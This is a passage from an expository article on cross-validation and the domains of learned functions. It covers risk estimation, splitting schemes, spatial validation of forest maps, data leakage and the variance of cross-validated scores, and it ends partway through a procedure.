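# Cross-validation and the undefined domain of learned functions

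## What a learned function is and what held-out data test

A learned function maps inputs to outputs using parameters fitted to examples. Its makers choose a general formula with many adjustable parameters, collect inputs paired with correct outputs, and run a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the formula roughly reproduces the pairs. To test the result, they usually keep some of the labelled examples out of the fitting and count the errors on those. Cross-validation does this systematically by splitting the data repeatedly, holding out each part in turn and averaging the errors. The resulting score describes a whole population of inputs. Someone with a single new input often needs to know whether that input lies in the region where the function works, but for most learned functions nobody has written that region down.

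### Functions with and without a stated precondition

Hand-written functions often report an error for inputs outside their domain. The POSIX standard for Unix-like operating systems (The Open Group, 2024) requires the square-root function to report a "domain error" for any finite argument below zero. In the programming language Python, asking for the square root of −25 stops the program with an error message, as Real Python's *Python Pit Stop* shows. According to the documentation of Python's *math* module, the function that counts combinations raises one kind of error for a negative argument and another for a non-integer argument.

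Such a guard enforces a precondition, a stated requirement on the input. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) sets out the general form. A specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition, and a function $F$ meets it if every input $I$ that satisfies the precondition gets an output that satisfies the postcondition:

$$\forall I:\quad I \models pre \;\Rightarrow\; (I, F(I)) \models post.$$

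For the square root, the precondition is $x \geq 0$, and the postcondition is that the output is non-negative and its square equals $x$, up to rounding. A tester can check both without reading the code. The same paper considers a function that takes any camera image and returns yes or no according to whether a pedestrian is present. The input type is easy to state (an array of pixels), but a full postcondition would have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and anyone who could write that definition would have little need to learn the function from examples.

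A classifier of handwritten digits takes greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each of the 784 pixels has one of 256 values, so there are $256^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{1888}$. The classifier's makers fit the function to 60,000 of these images, each labelled with the correct digit. Given an image, the function computes a score for each of the ten digits and returns the digit with the highest score. If the image is a photograph of a shoe shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, the function does the same arithmetic and still returns a digit. No error occurs, because nobody wrote a condition that excludes such images.

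The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) defines a neural network as a function $f : \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m$, from lists of $n$ real numbers to lists of $m$ real numbers. Under this definition, the network gives an output even when a pixel value is −3, which no greyscale image contains. Repeating the calculation does not help either. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) points out that a model that stops learning after training is deterministic. It always gives the same response to the same input, so it will label the shoe as the same digit every time.

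### Accepted inputs, intended domain, reliable domain

In mathematics, the domain of a function is the set of inputs on which it has a value. For learned functions, people use the word for at least three different sets, and much confusion comes from conflating them.

The *accepted inputs* are everything the function will compute an output for. For the digit classifier, this means all $10^{1888}$ arrays. The training images are a tiny fraction of these, but that is less of a concern because almost all the arrays look like television static and nobody will submit most of them.

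The *intended domain* is the set of inputs that the makers mean the function to be used on, here images of a single handwritten digit. It is usually far smaller than the set of accepted inputs. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) describes a network that predicts the probability of cancer within five years from a patient's age and one other number. An analyst might care only about how it classifies children under ten. The paper calls such a subset a "restriction domain of interest" and defines the restricted function as the original one with every input outside the subset removed. Safety engineers call the written description of the input space the operational design domain, as *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* notes. "Images of one handwritten digit" is a start on such a description, but it is vague, and a computer cannot check it against 784 numbers.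 The verification textbook illustrates its chapter on properties with a handwritten 7, a brighter copy, and a copy with a dot in the top left corner. Most people would accept all three as sevens, but the description does not specify how much brighter the image can get, or how many dots it can have, before it leaves the intended domain.

The *reliable domain* is the set of inputs on which the function's error stays below a stated tolerance. It depends on the function that fitting produced, regardless of what the makers intended. A sloppily written 4 that the classifier misclassifies as a 9 is in the intended domain but outside the reliable one. A printed 4 may be in the reliable domain but outside the intended one, if the makers meant the classifier only for handwriting and it also classifies print correctly. The shoe has no correct digit, so no digit returned for it can be within tolerance.

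Finding the edge of the reliable domain by experiment would resemble domain testing, in which testers of ordinary software divide the input space into regions that the program treats differently and put test cases on and near the borders. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) describes a strategy that White and Cohen proposed in 1980: for an input space of $N$ dimensions, choose $N$ cases on a border and one close to it, which is enough to detect a straight border that has shifted parallel to itself. The paper argues that these techniques do not carry over easily to learned classifiers, because usually neither the border in the specification nor the border in the code is available. It also compares a hand-coded classifier with several models trained on 5,000 points sampled from it at random. The models' boundary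 errors were highly complicated and unlike the coding errors that domain testing assumes. The edge of the reliable domain is harder to locate than these borders between one answer and another, because finding it also requires knowing where the answers are right.

Some researchers try to reconstruct a precondition after training. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024) uses the trained network to compute conditions on the data, then uses those conditions to judge whether to trust a prediction on unseen data. Usually, researchers only measure how often the function is wrong.

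### Loss, risk and training error

To measure error, we first choose a *loss*, a number $L(y, f(x))$ that measures how bad the output $f(x)$ is when the truth is $y$. For the digit classifier, the natural loss is 0 for the right digit and 1 for a wrong one. For a function that predicts a quantity, a common loss is the squared difference $(y - f(x))^2$.

The *risk* is the expected loss on inputs from a stated distribution. Write $P$ for a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and correct outputs, with density $p$. For the digits, $P$ might describe the images that pass through one sorting office in a year: which ones turn up, how often, and with what true digit. The risk of $f$ under $P$ is

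$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(y, f(x))\big] = \int L(y, f(x))\, p(x,y)\, dx\, dy.$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, a risk of 0.02 means that the function misreads two images in a hundred in the long run. Duin and Pekalska (2005), in *Domain based classification*, call this quantity the true error. (Usage varies. In Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, the same expectation goes by the name of loss, and "risk" refers to an average over possible training samples.)

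Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can evaluate the integral. What the makers have is a finite sample, and they normally make the *i.i.d. assumption*: all the examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. An obvious substitute for the risk is then the *training error*, the average loss on the same examples that they used for fitting,

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i)).$$

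This substitute is too optimistic. Take any function $g$ that someone fixed before seeing the data. Its average loss on the sample is sometimes above its risk and sometimes below, and the expected value is exactly $R_P(g)$. The fitted function $\hat f$ is different, because the procedure picked it out of a whole family for having the lowest average loss on this very sample. Its training error is therefore no higher than that of any $g$ in the family, lucky or unlucky. Taking expectations over samples gives

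$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(\hat f)\big] \;\leq\; \min_g R_P(g) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_P(\hat f)\big].$$

On average, the training error is lower than the risk of the best function in the family, and the chosen function can be no better than that one. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, explains that the same noise in the training data influences both the fit and the score. Statisticians call the gap between the training error and the chosen function's risk "optimism", a name that Lei traces to a 1986 paper by Bradley Efron.

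Suppose least-squares regression fits $D$ parameters to $n$ examples, the true relation belongs to the family of functions being fitted, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The expected training error is then $\sigma^2(1 - D/n)$, while the expected squared error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs is $\sigma^2(1 + D/n)$. With ten parameters and fifty examples, these are $0.8\sigma^2$ and $1.2\sigma^2$, so the expected training error is a third lower than the expected error on fresh outcomes.

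A function *overfits* when it follows the accidents of its sample so closely that its performance on new data suffers. An extreme case is a digit "classifier" that stores all 60,000 training images with their labels, returns the stored label for any of those images, and returns 7 for everything else. Provided no image appears twice with different labels, its training error is zero. If the ten digits are equally common and exact repeats are rare, its risk is about 90%. Real families of functions fall between this lookup table and a formula too rigid to follow the data at all. Arlot and Celisse describe choosing among them as a trade-off. A small family may contain nothing close to the truth, while a huge one (their example is all continuous functions on an interval) contains something close but clearly overfits.

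### What held-out data measure

The remedy is to keep some labelled examples away from the fitting. These *held-out data* serve only to measure error. Suppose there are $m$ of them, all from $P$, and the function $f$ is already fixed when they come into play. Each loss $L(y_j, f(x_j))$ then has expected value $R_P(f)$, and so does their average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(y_j, f(x_j))\right] = R_P(f).$$

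This proves that a held-out average is an unbiased estimate of the risk of a fixed function, meaning that it has no systematic error. The estimate from a particular held-out sample can still be too low by chance. The proof assumes that the examples come from $P$ and had no influence on $f$. It fails if the makers try fifty functions on the held-out data and report the best score, because they have then used the held-out data to choose $f$.

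The argument does not depend on what is inside $f$, which can be a straight line or a network with a billion parameters. This largely explains why held-out testing became the standard way to judge learned functions, whose parameters people can rarely interpret.

The idea is older than machine learning. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, traces it to a 1931 study by Larson, who divided an educational data set at random and measured how far a regression's performance fell between the half that produced it and the half that tested it. In 1941 Horst found a similar drop when predicting success in marriage. A single split has an obvious cost, though: the held-out examples contribute nothing to the fit. In 1968 Mosteller and Tukey described a way round this. Set aside one case, fit to the rest, test on the case set aside, and repeat for every case,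 which in their words "squeezes the data almost dry". The score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, \hat f_{-i}(x_i)\big),$$

where $\hat f_{-i}$ is the function fitted without example $i$. This is leave-one-out cross-validation, and other kinds of split hold out larger parts at a time.

David Allen, Mervyn Stone and Seymour Geisser gave the method its modern form in the 1970s. Allen's version, for regression, was called PRESS, and Golub, Heath and Wahba treat it as ordinary cross-validation. Stone used the score to choose between predictors as well as to assess them, and reported that Geisser had independently arrived at the same way of choosing. Geisser also had a philosophical motive. He argued in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (1975) that statisticians should shift their emphasis from the parameters of models to statements about things one can observe. Stone preferred the word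 "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

### When the inputs in use differ

The held-out average estimates $R_P(f)$, the risk under the distribution $P$ that supplied the data. If we use the function on data from a different distribution $Q$, the relevant risk is $R_Q(f)$, but the held-out average still estimates $R_P(f)$. This difference between distributions is called *distribution shift*. For example, the sorting office may buy a new scanner, or start handling mail from a country where people write a 1 with a long upstroke that makes it look like a 7. The held-out average won't reflect either change because the held-out images came from the old scanner and the old mail.

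Duin and Pekalska give cases where this problem exists from the start. The makers of a face detector cannot sample "non-faces" properly, since they may not know where people will use it. Engineers who want examples of a broken machine may have to break one on purpose, and the resulting faults may not resemble those that occur in service. A mining company may have many samples from one area and none from the next, where the geology is entirely different. For such cases, Duin and Pekalska propose dropping the assumption that the training set represents a distribution and requiring only that it be well spread over a domain, which they define as a bounded set of possible inputs.

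The difference between a distribution and a set matters even without distribution shift, because a distribution assigns weights to inputs and the risk depends on those weights. Adding a thousand copies of one easily read 1 to the held-out images lowers the error rate, although the copies provide no information about any other image. Inputs that $P$ almost never produces have little effect on the risk, however badly the function does on them.

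The held-out data in cross-validation are a good way to estimate how often the function errs on average over inputs from $P$. Whether a user can rely on the function for a particular input is a separate question. If the sorting office never sees a picture of a shoe, a classifier that returns 8 for every shoe can have exactly the same risk as one that stops with an error message.

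## Splitting the data to match the intended use

A held-out score estimates the risk under whatever distribution the held-out examples represent. If a hospital holds out random scans from its archive, the score estimates error on more scans like those in the archive, many from patients whose other scans are in the training data. To estimate error at hospitals that contributed no training data, several hospitals can pool their scans and hold out one hospital at a time. Both results are called "cross-validated error", but they can differ greatly.

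### The basic procedures

The simplest procedure is a single hold-out, in which we shuffle the examples, fit the model to four fifths of them, and average the loss on the rest. It needs only one fit, so it is the natural choice when a fit takes days or weeks. Giving up a fifth of the data hardly matters with a million examples, but with two hundred, the test set has only forty and the score depends heavily on which forty they are.

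K-fold cross-validation uses every example for both purposes:

1. Shuffle the data and divide them into K equal parts, or folds.
2. Fit to all the folds except one, and compute the losses on that one.
3. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, then average all the losses.

K-fold cross-validation takes K fits, and people usually choose K = 5 or 10. With 1,000 examples and ten folds, each fit uses 900. Developers then normally fit a final function to all 1,000 examples and deploy it. The score therefore measures functions trained on 900 examples, which tend to be slightly worse than the deployed one.

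Leave-one-out is the extreme case where K equals the number of examples, so 1,000 examples mean 1,000 fits. It suits small data sets, and a few methods for which a shortcut exists. In least-squares regression, one fit to all the data is enough, because the error on example $i$ when it is left out equals

$$\frac{e_i}{1-h_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the ordinary residual and $h_i$, the leverage, measures how strongly the fitted value at example $i$ follows its own outcome. An example with leverage 0.5 has a held-out error twice its ordinary residual.

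*Stratified* K-fold gives every fold roughly the same mix of classes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a tumour. With ten random folds, each fold has about a 12% chance of containing no tumour, so on average more than one of the ten can't be used to measure tumour detection. Stratifying puts two tumour scans in each fold and requires no extra model fits, so there is little reason to skip it when a class is rare.

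*Repeated* K-fold runs K-fold R times, reshuffling the data each time, for a total of RK fits. It makes sense when each fit takes little compute and the score changes noticeably from one shuffle to the next. Monte Carlo cross-validation is a looser alternative that draws a new random test set each time, without ensuring that every example appears in a test set.

### How much noise the splitting adds

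That last difference turns out to matter. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derive an exact formula for the variance of a cross-validated score. They treat each example as having two weights: $v_i$, its share of all the test evaluations, and $w_i$, its share of all the training. Each set of weights adds up to 1. When joint effects of several examples are small, the variance is approximately

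$$\sigma_V^2\sum_i v_i^2+\sigma_T^2\sum_i w_i^2+2\gamma\sum_i v_i w_i .$$

Here $\sigma_V^2$ measures how much examples differ in their effect on the score when tested, $\sigma_T^2$ does the same for their effect through training, and $\gamma$ is the covariance of the two effects. The expression is smallest when every weight equals $1/n$. K-fold achieves this automatically, since every example is in the test fold once and in the training data K − 1 times. Monte Carlo splitting doesn't. With $S$ splits, a training share $p$ and a test share $q = 1-p$, it adds

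$$\frac{\sigma_V^2\,p/q\;+\;\sigma_T^2\,q/p\;-\;2\gamma}{nS}.$$

If the training terms are negligible, ten random splits of 90% and 10% have nearly twice the variance of ten-fold cross-validation, for the same ten fits. Ten-fold cross-validation has a variance of $\sigma_V^2/n$, and the random splits add $0.9\,\sigma_V^2/n$ because about 35% of the examples never appear in any of the ten test sets, while others appear two or three times. The training terms are roughly negligible when the score uses the same smooth loss that the fitting minimised. The extra variance shrinks in proportion to $1/S$ as the number of splits $S$ grows.

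O'Connell and Speiser also dispute the common claim that using many folds gives a high-variance score because the training sets overlap so much. The overlap does make the held-out losses correlated, but in K-fold cross-validation the correlations add up to the same total for every K, to first order. Leave-one-out has no noise from random splitting, and it has the lowest variance of any K-fold scheme provided that more training data does not increase the remaining variance. Under one further condition, one run with many folds gives a lower-variance score than repeated runs with few folds, for the same total number of fits.

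The AUC, the probability that a function ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, is an exception. Ordinary K-fold compares only pairs that share a fold, so more folds mean fewer pairs, and in the simulations five folds worked better than ten. *Paired* K-fold fixes this by splitting the positives and negatives separately and holding out every combination of one fold from each. This requires K² fits.

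The main simulations fit a single simple smoother to two-dimensional inputs, so they don't show how large the smaller terms are for big networks. The theory also assumes i.i.d. examples, but ten scans of one patient are not independent, and balanced weights don't correct for that.

### Tuning and nested cross-validation

Most learning methods have settings that fitting does not determine, such as the depth of a decision tree or the strength of a penalty on large parameters. People usually try several settings and keep the one with the best cross-validated score. That score is biased for the same reason that training error is. Suppose fifty candidates all guess at random between two equally common classes, and each is tested on 100 held-out examples. Every candidate has a true error of 50%, but if their guesses are independent, the luckiest will have a measured error of about 39%.

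Nested cross-validation keeps the choice away from the final test:

1. Divide the data into outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the remaining data, run an ordinary cross-validation for every setting and choose the best.
3. Fit with that setting to all the remaining data, and compute the losses on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for every outer fold and average.

Different outer folds may choose different settings, so the result describes the whole routine of tuning and fitting. To get the function for use, the makers run steps 2 and 3 once more on all the data, without an outer fold. Five outer folds, five inner folds and twenty settings require 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 fits before that final run. With plenty of data, the makers can use a three-way split, which takes much less computation. They fit on one part, choose settings on another, and test once on the third.

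Many researchers do neither. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) write in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* that most studies in ecology and the geosciences select their model by cross-validation alone, and often use it to judge the final map too. They accept this as a possible compromise when data are scarce, but otherwise prefer a separate test set.

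### What each split tests

None of these procedures determines which examples belong together. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, uses the example of predicting pupils' marks across several schools. Holding out individual pupils tests predictions for new pupils at schools already in the training set, while holding out entire schools tests predictions for pupils at other schools.

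The gap can be as large as the scale allows. In a hypothetical dataset, 100 patients have ten scans each, half the patients have a disease, and all ten scans of a patient get the same label. Two scans of the same patient always resemble each other more than scans of different patients, because bones and organs have individual shapes, and nothing in the images is related to the disease. The learned function copies the label of the most similar training scan.

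With ten random folds of 100 scans each, a held-out scan has about eight scans of the same patient in the training data. The function copies the label of one of them and scores close to 100%. Leave-one-out gives the same result, since the training data then contain all nine other scans of the patient. Assigning patients rather than scans to folds keeps all ten scans of a patient together. The most similar training scan then comes from a different patient, and the score falls to about 50%, which is chance level.

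This *grouped* K-fold requires no more model fits than ordinary K-fold, but its score is noisier because the data contain 100 independent patients, not 1,000 independent scans. If all 100 patients went through the same scanner, holding out patients doesn't test how well the model works on other scanners.

A grouped split, which holds out whole patients, can underestimate accuracy when the function will also be used on patients from its training data. Suppose a function is right on 98% of scans from patients in its training data and 70% of scans from others. In a clinic where a fifth of the scans come from known patients, the expected accuracy is 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 70% = 75.6%. Neither splitting by scan nor splitting by patient gives this figure alone. A device that only monitors patients already enrolled should be tested on their later scans, because holding out patients would underestimate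 its accuracy.

The same problem arises with time. If the makers hold out random days from a five-year record, the function can predict each missing day from the days before and after it. In use, it has only past data. Keevers therefore recommends a rolling forecast: fit to the data up to some date, test on what comes next, move the date forward, and repeat. This requires one fit per date, and the early fits have little data. The makers also need to check when each label became known. If the label is "readmitted within 30 days", the 30-day window for a patient discharged a week before the test period extends into that period. Such patients must be removed from the training data, since nobody would have known their labels on the day of the forecast.

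### The dispute over forest maps

Ecologists have argued about these choices more than most researchers, because they map entire continents from a few thousand measured spots. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) examines maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare. The team aggregated inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. They then fitted a random forest (an average over many decision trees) to predict biomass from satellite, climate and terrain data.

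They tested it first with ten random folds, then with 44 folds made of geographical clusters. They compared both results with those of a "null model" that ignores the inputs and always predicts the average of its training data.

| Test | R² (share of variation predicted) | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 (19%) |
| 44 spatial folds | 0.14 | 77.5 (26%) |
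| Null model | – | 82 (27.7%) |

In a further test, Ploton and colleagues held out one square at a time and removed all the training squares within a given radius of it. R² was about 0.50 with no training squares removed, about 0.15 with a radius of 50 kilometres, and virtually zero beyond 100 kilometres.

The likely explanation, as in the patient example, is that the first model inferred roughly where a square was from its inputs and gave it the biomass of its neighbours. Biomass is correlated between squares up to about 120 kilometres apart, and a second random forest given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the first. The satellite and environmental inputs could also predict a square's location with an error of about 25 kilometres.

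Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that spatial cross-validation measures the wrong quantity. A map's accuracy is the average error over all its cells, many of which may lie close to a measured one. Spatial splits test only cells far from the training data and also remove whole kinds of environment from that data.

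They supported this with a simulation that treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They drew 500 cells from the map as training data, fitted a random forest, and computed its actual error over the entire map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the cells. Random K-fold was nearly unbiased when the cells came from a regular grid or a simple random sample, but too optimistic when they came in clusters. Both spatial methods were too pessimistic in all three cases, and the exclusion-zone method was severely so.

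Their remedy is a *probability sample*, a set of new test locations chosen by a random procedure that gives every cell a known, positive chance of selection. The estimate is then unbiased however similar neighbouring cells are, because the randomness comes from the choice of locations and requires no assumption about the forest. This argument is sound, but the method requires measuring trees at randomly chosen places in a rainforest. The mappers use cross-validation mainly because they can't collect those measurements.

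The two sides disagree less about the African data than the titles suggest. Those inventories come in dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and random folds were also too optimistic in the Amazon simulation when samples were clustered this way. The 0.53 is therefore probably too high for the whole map. The 0.14 may well be too low for the whole map but a reasonable guide to forests far from any inventory. The main question is whether someone wants the average error over a given map or the error in places without measurements nearby.

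Linnenbrink and colleagues try to make that choice by measurement. They compute the distance from each cell of the map to the nearest training point, then build folds in which the distances from test points to training points have a similar distribution. If the training points are spread evenly over the map, the folds are nearly random. If the map extends far beyond the points, the folds are large separate blocks. In an extended version of the Amazon simulation, this method gave reliable error estimates for random, biased and clustered samples. The estimates were still too optimistic when the model had to predict for an entirely new region, unless they restricted the comparison to the map's "area of applicability", the part similar enough to the training data. Linnenbrink and Meyer helped to develop the method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

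Researchers still use spatial folds. *Managed rainforests support higher carbon density and sequestration in the Congo Basin* grouped about 825,000 one-hectare squares by their coordinates and generally held out one of ten clusters at a time.

### Leakage

A split can match the intended use and still fail if information about the test answers reaches the model during training. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), define leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from data collection, sampling or preprocessing.

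Preprocessing data before splitting it is an easy mistake to make. Suppose a researcher has 50 patients and 5,000 measurements of each, all pure noise. She keeps the twenty measurements that correlate best with the diagnosis, then cross-validates a model on them. With so many candidates, the best will have a correlation of about 0.5 by chance. Because she used all 50 diagnoses to find them, the correlation tends to hold in every held-out fold too, and the model looks accurate. She should instead treat selection as part of fitting and redo it inside each fold, using only that fold's training data. The same applies to filling in missing values and rescaling, although rescaling before the split usually does less damage.

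Duplicates are the second form. If the same photograph is in the archive twice, a random split will often put one copy on each side. Cropped or recompressed copies cause the same problem and are harder to find. The makers should remove the duplicates or keep all copies of a photograph in one fold.

The third form is an input that encodes the answer. A model that predicts which patients have an infection may receive a column of prescribed antibiotics, which doctors filled in after making the diagnosis. No way of dividing the rows will expose this, because the column is equally informative in the training data and the held-out data, but it is blank when the model has to make a real prediction. Someone has to check whether each input would be available when the prediction is made.

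Kapoor and Narayanan collected 20 papers, from 17 fields, that reported errors in their own field's use of machine learning. The errors affected 329 papers in total. All 20 papers reported leakage, and six reported more than one type. The count is a lower bound and cannot be used to estimate the fraction of published results that suffer from leakage, because different fields describe the problem in different words and the search was not systematic.

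For language models, the corresponding problem is *contamination*, the presence of test material in the training data. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many test sets are also posted, often with solutions. A model may then answer a test question because the solution was in its training text, and its score will overstate how well it does on unpublished questions. Searching the training text for exact copies helps, but it misses translations, paraphrases and forum threads that discuss a solution. Outsiders usually can't search the training text at all. Questions that were written after the developers stopped collecting text, or that have never been public, avoid the problem until they get into a later training set.

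### From intended use to split

Choosing a split starts with stating what will be new about the inputs when the model is used and what the training data will already contain. The table gives starting points for common cases.

| Intended use | Split |
|---|---|
| More records from the same patients, sites and period | Random K-fold; stratified if a class is rare |
| New patients, customers or pupils | Hold out whole people, with all their records |
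| New hospitals, schools or factories | Hold out whole sites |
| Next month's cases | Train on the past and test on the next period; drop training cases whose outcomes were not yet known |
| A map with evenly spread measurements | A new probability sample if possible, otherwise random K-fold |
| A map with clustered measurements | A new probability sample if possible, otherwise folds with matching distances |
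| A region without any measurements | Hold out whole regions, and expect the score to be optimistic |
| A mixture of known and new cases | Test each kind separately and weight the scores by their shares in use |

Two requirements apply to every row. If the developers also tuned settings, they need nested cross-validation or a separate test set, and both levels of splitting should follow the same rule. Every step that learns from the data must use only the training part.

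## Reading a cross-validation score

Suppose a developer chooses a suitable split, runs ten-fold cross-validation and gets an error rate of 12%. The developer then fits the function they will deploy to all the examples, which leaves no held-out data to test it on. Anyone who wants to use the 12% first needs to know which function's error it estimates and how far off it may be.

### The model in hand and the average model

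Write $X$ for the table of training inputs, $Y$ for their outcomes, and $\hat f$ for the function fitted to all of them. The error of the model in hand is its expected loss on a new example $(x_0, y_0)$ from the same distribution:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{XY} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(y_0, \hat f(x_0)) \,\big|\, X, Y\big].$$

This is the risk of $\hat f$. Another training set of the same size would have produced another function with another risk. The average over all such training sets is

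$$\mathrm{Err} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Err}_{XY}\big].$$

A hospital about to use a particular model wants to know $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$, while a researcher comparing two learning methods is more interested in $\mathrm{Err}$. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, show that for least-squares regression the score is a better estimate of $\mathrm{Err}$ than of $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$. They also prove that the score is statistically independent of $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$ given the inputs $X$.

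The theorem assumes squared-error loss and a true linear relation, $y_i = x_i^\top\theta + \varepsilon_i$, with independent normal noise of constant variance $\sigma^2$. The proof is short:

1. Add $x_i^\top\kappa$ to every outcome, for any fixed vector $\kappa$. Every least-squares fit shifts its coefficients by exactly $\kappa$, so each held-out prediction moves by the same amount as its outcome. The errors don't change, and neither does the score.
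2. Let $\hat\theta$ be the coefficients fitted to all the data, and choose $\kappa = -\hat\theta$. The outcomes then become the residuals of the full fit. The score therefore depends on the data only through $X$ and those residuals.
3. The error of the model in hand is $\sigma^2 + (\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma(\hat\theta-\theta)$, where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x_0x_0^\top]$. It depends on the data only through $\hat\theta$.
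4. A classical result for this model says that, given $X$, the coefficients $\hat\theta$ and the residuals are independent. The score and $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$ are therefore independent too.

Suppose two laboratories have identical inputs but different random noise in their outcomes, and each fits and cross-validates a model. The theorem implies that the second laboratory's score is just as informative about the first laboratory's model as the first laboratory's own score.

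How much this matters depends on how far $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$ is from $\mathrm{Err}$. With 100 examples and 20 independent normal inputs, $\mathrm{Err}$ is about $1.25\sigma^2$, and $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$ varies around it with a standard deviation of about $0.09\sigma^2$. Cross-validation can estimate $\mathrm{Err}$ but gives almost no information about whether this particular model is better or worse than average. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the number of examples grows, the difference between $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$ and $\mathrm{Err}$ becomes negligible. If both numbers grow in proportion, the difference stays as large as the other errors in the estimate, and the correlation between the score and $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$ tends to zero.

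The same theorem covers several alternatives to cross-validation, including the bootstrap (which refits the model to samples drawn with replacement from the data) and a single split followed by a refit on all the data. The result is milder outside least squares, where the evidence comes from simulations. Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation for logistic regression and a weak one for regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

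A developer who cares about one specific model can avoid the problem by testing that model on held-out data and deploying it without refitting. But the test set may be small and the estimate noisy. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the noise by combining the model's own test result with the average result from many other random splits. One version weights the two by precision, so the average counts for less when the models from different splits differ more in true error.

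They tried this on bicycle-rental records, training random forests on 80 records and testing on 220. The true squared error averaged 17,665. The model's own test result missed it by 2,050 on average, and ordinary cross-validation missed it by 2,040. The two combined estimators missed it by 1,925 and 1,940, an improvement of about 6%. The accompanying 95% intervals did well on these data, but in a simulation with yes-or-no outcomes they contained the true value as little as 85% of the time.

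### The cost of smaller training sets

For least squares, a formula gives the size of the pessimism that comes from fitting to only $(K-1)/K$ of the data. With $p$ normal inputs, the average error is

$$\mathrm{Err} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right).$$

With 20 inputs and 100 examples, ten-fold cross-validation trains each model on 90 examples instead of 100, which raises the expected score by about 3%. Two-fold cross-validation trains on 50 and raises the score by about 35%. Leave-one-out trains on 99 and raises it by 0.3%.

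More data do not always remove this bias. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, study logistic regression when the number of predictors grows in proportion to the number of patients. If the ratio of predictors to patients is $\kappa$, K-fold cross-validation converges to the performance of a model fitted at the higher ratio $\kappa K/(K-1)$. For a study with 0.1 predictors per patient, this ratio is 0.111 with ten folds and 0.2 with two. The higher ratio can exceed the limit beyond which logistic regression has no finite solution. The fits inside the folds then fail, although the fit to the full data exists.

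### Why the usual interval is too narrow

People often compute a confidence interval for the score by treating the $n$ held-out losses $e_1, \dots, e_n$ as independent measurements. They divide the standard deviation of the losses by $\sqrt n$ to get a standard error. A 90% interval then extends 1.64 standard errors either side of the average loss.

The losses aren't independent, because each example helps to train the functions that the other folds test. By symmetry, three numbers describe the whole pattern: the variance $a_1$ of a single loss, the covariance $a_2$ of two losses in the same fold, and the covariance $a_3$ of two losses in different folds. If each fold holds $b$ examples, the variance of the score is

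$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{a_1 + (b-1)\,a_2 + (n-b)\,a_3}{n}.$$

The usual interval includes only the first term of the variance. With 90 examples and ten folds, the weights are 1/90, 8/90 and 81/90, so even a small covariance between folds has a large effect. If losses in different folds have a correlation of 0.01 and $a_2$ is zero, the variance is 81% larger than the first term.

Bates and colleagues show the consequences in a simulation with 90 observations of 1,000 features, of which only four affect the outcome. Even the best possible classifier would be wrong 20% of the time. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, then computed the usual 90% interval. Such an interval should miss the true error 10% of the time, but it missed 31%. The usual formula had underestimated the variance by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to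 be about 1.6 times as wide. The usual intervals also performed poorly in least-squares regression with only 20 features, until there were about 400 observations.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimator of $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$ exists based on a single run of cross-validation, so estimating $a_2$ and $a_3$ from the same run can't give one. Consider estimators built from products of pairs of losses. If $\mu$ is the expected loss, the three kinds of product have expected values $a_1+\mu^2$, $a_2+\mu^2$ and $a_3+\mu^2$. The unknown $\mu^2$ cancels only if the weights on the three add up to zero, but the weights in the variance formula add up to one.

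The repair that Bates and colleagues propose is called nested cross-validation. It has the same layout as the tuning procedure of that name, with an inner cross-validation inside an outer one, but it serves to measure how wrong a cross-validated score tends to be:

1. Set one fold aside and run ordinary cross-validation on the others. This gives an estimated error.
2. Fit the model to all of those other folds and compute its average loss on the fold set aside.
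3. Square the difference between the two figures. This overstates the error of cross-validation, because the fold set aside is itself a small, noisy sample.
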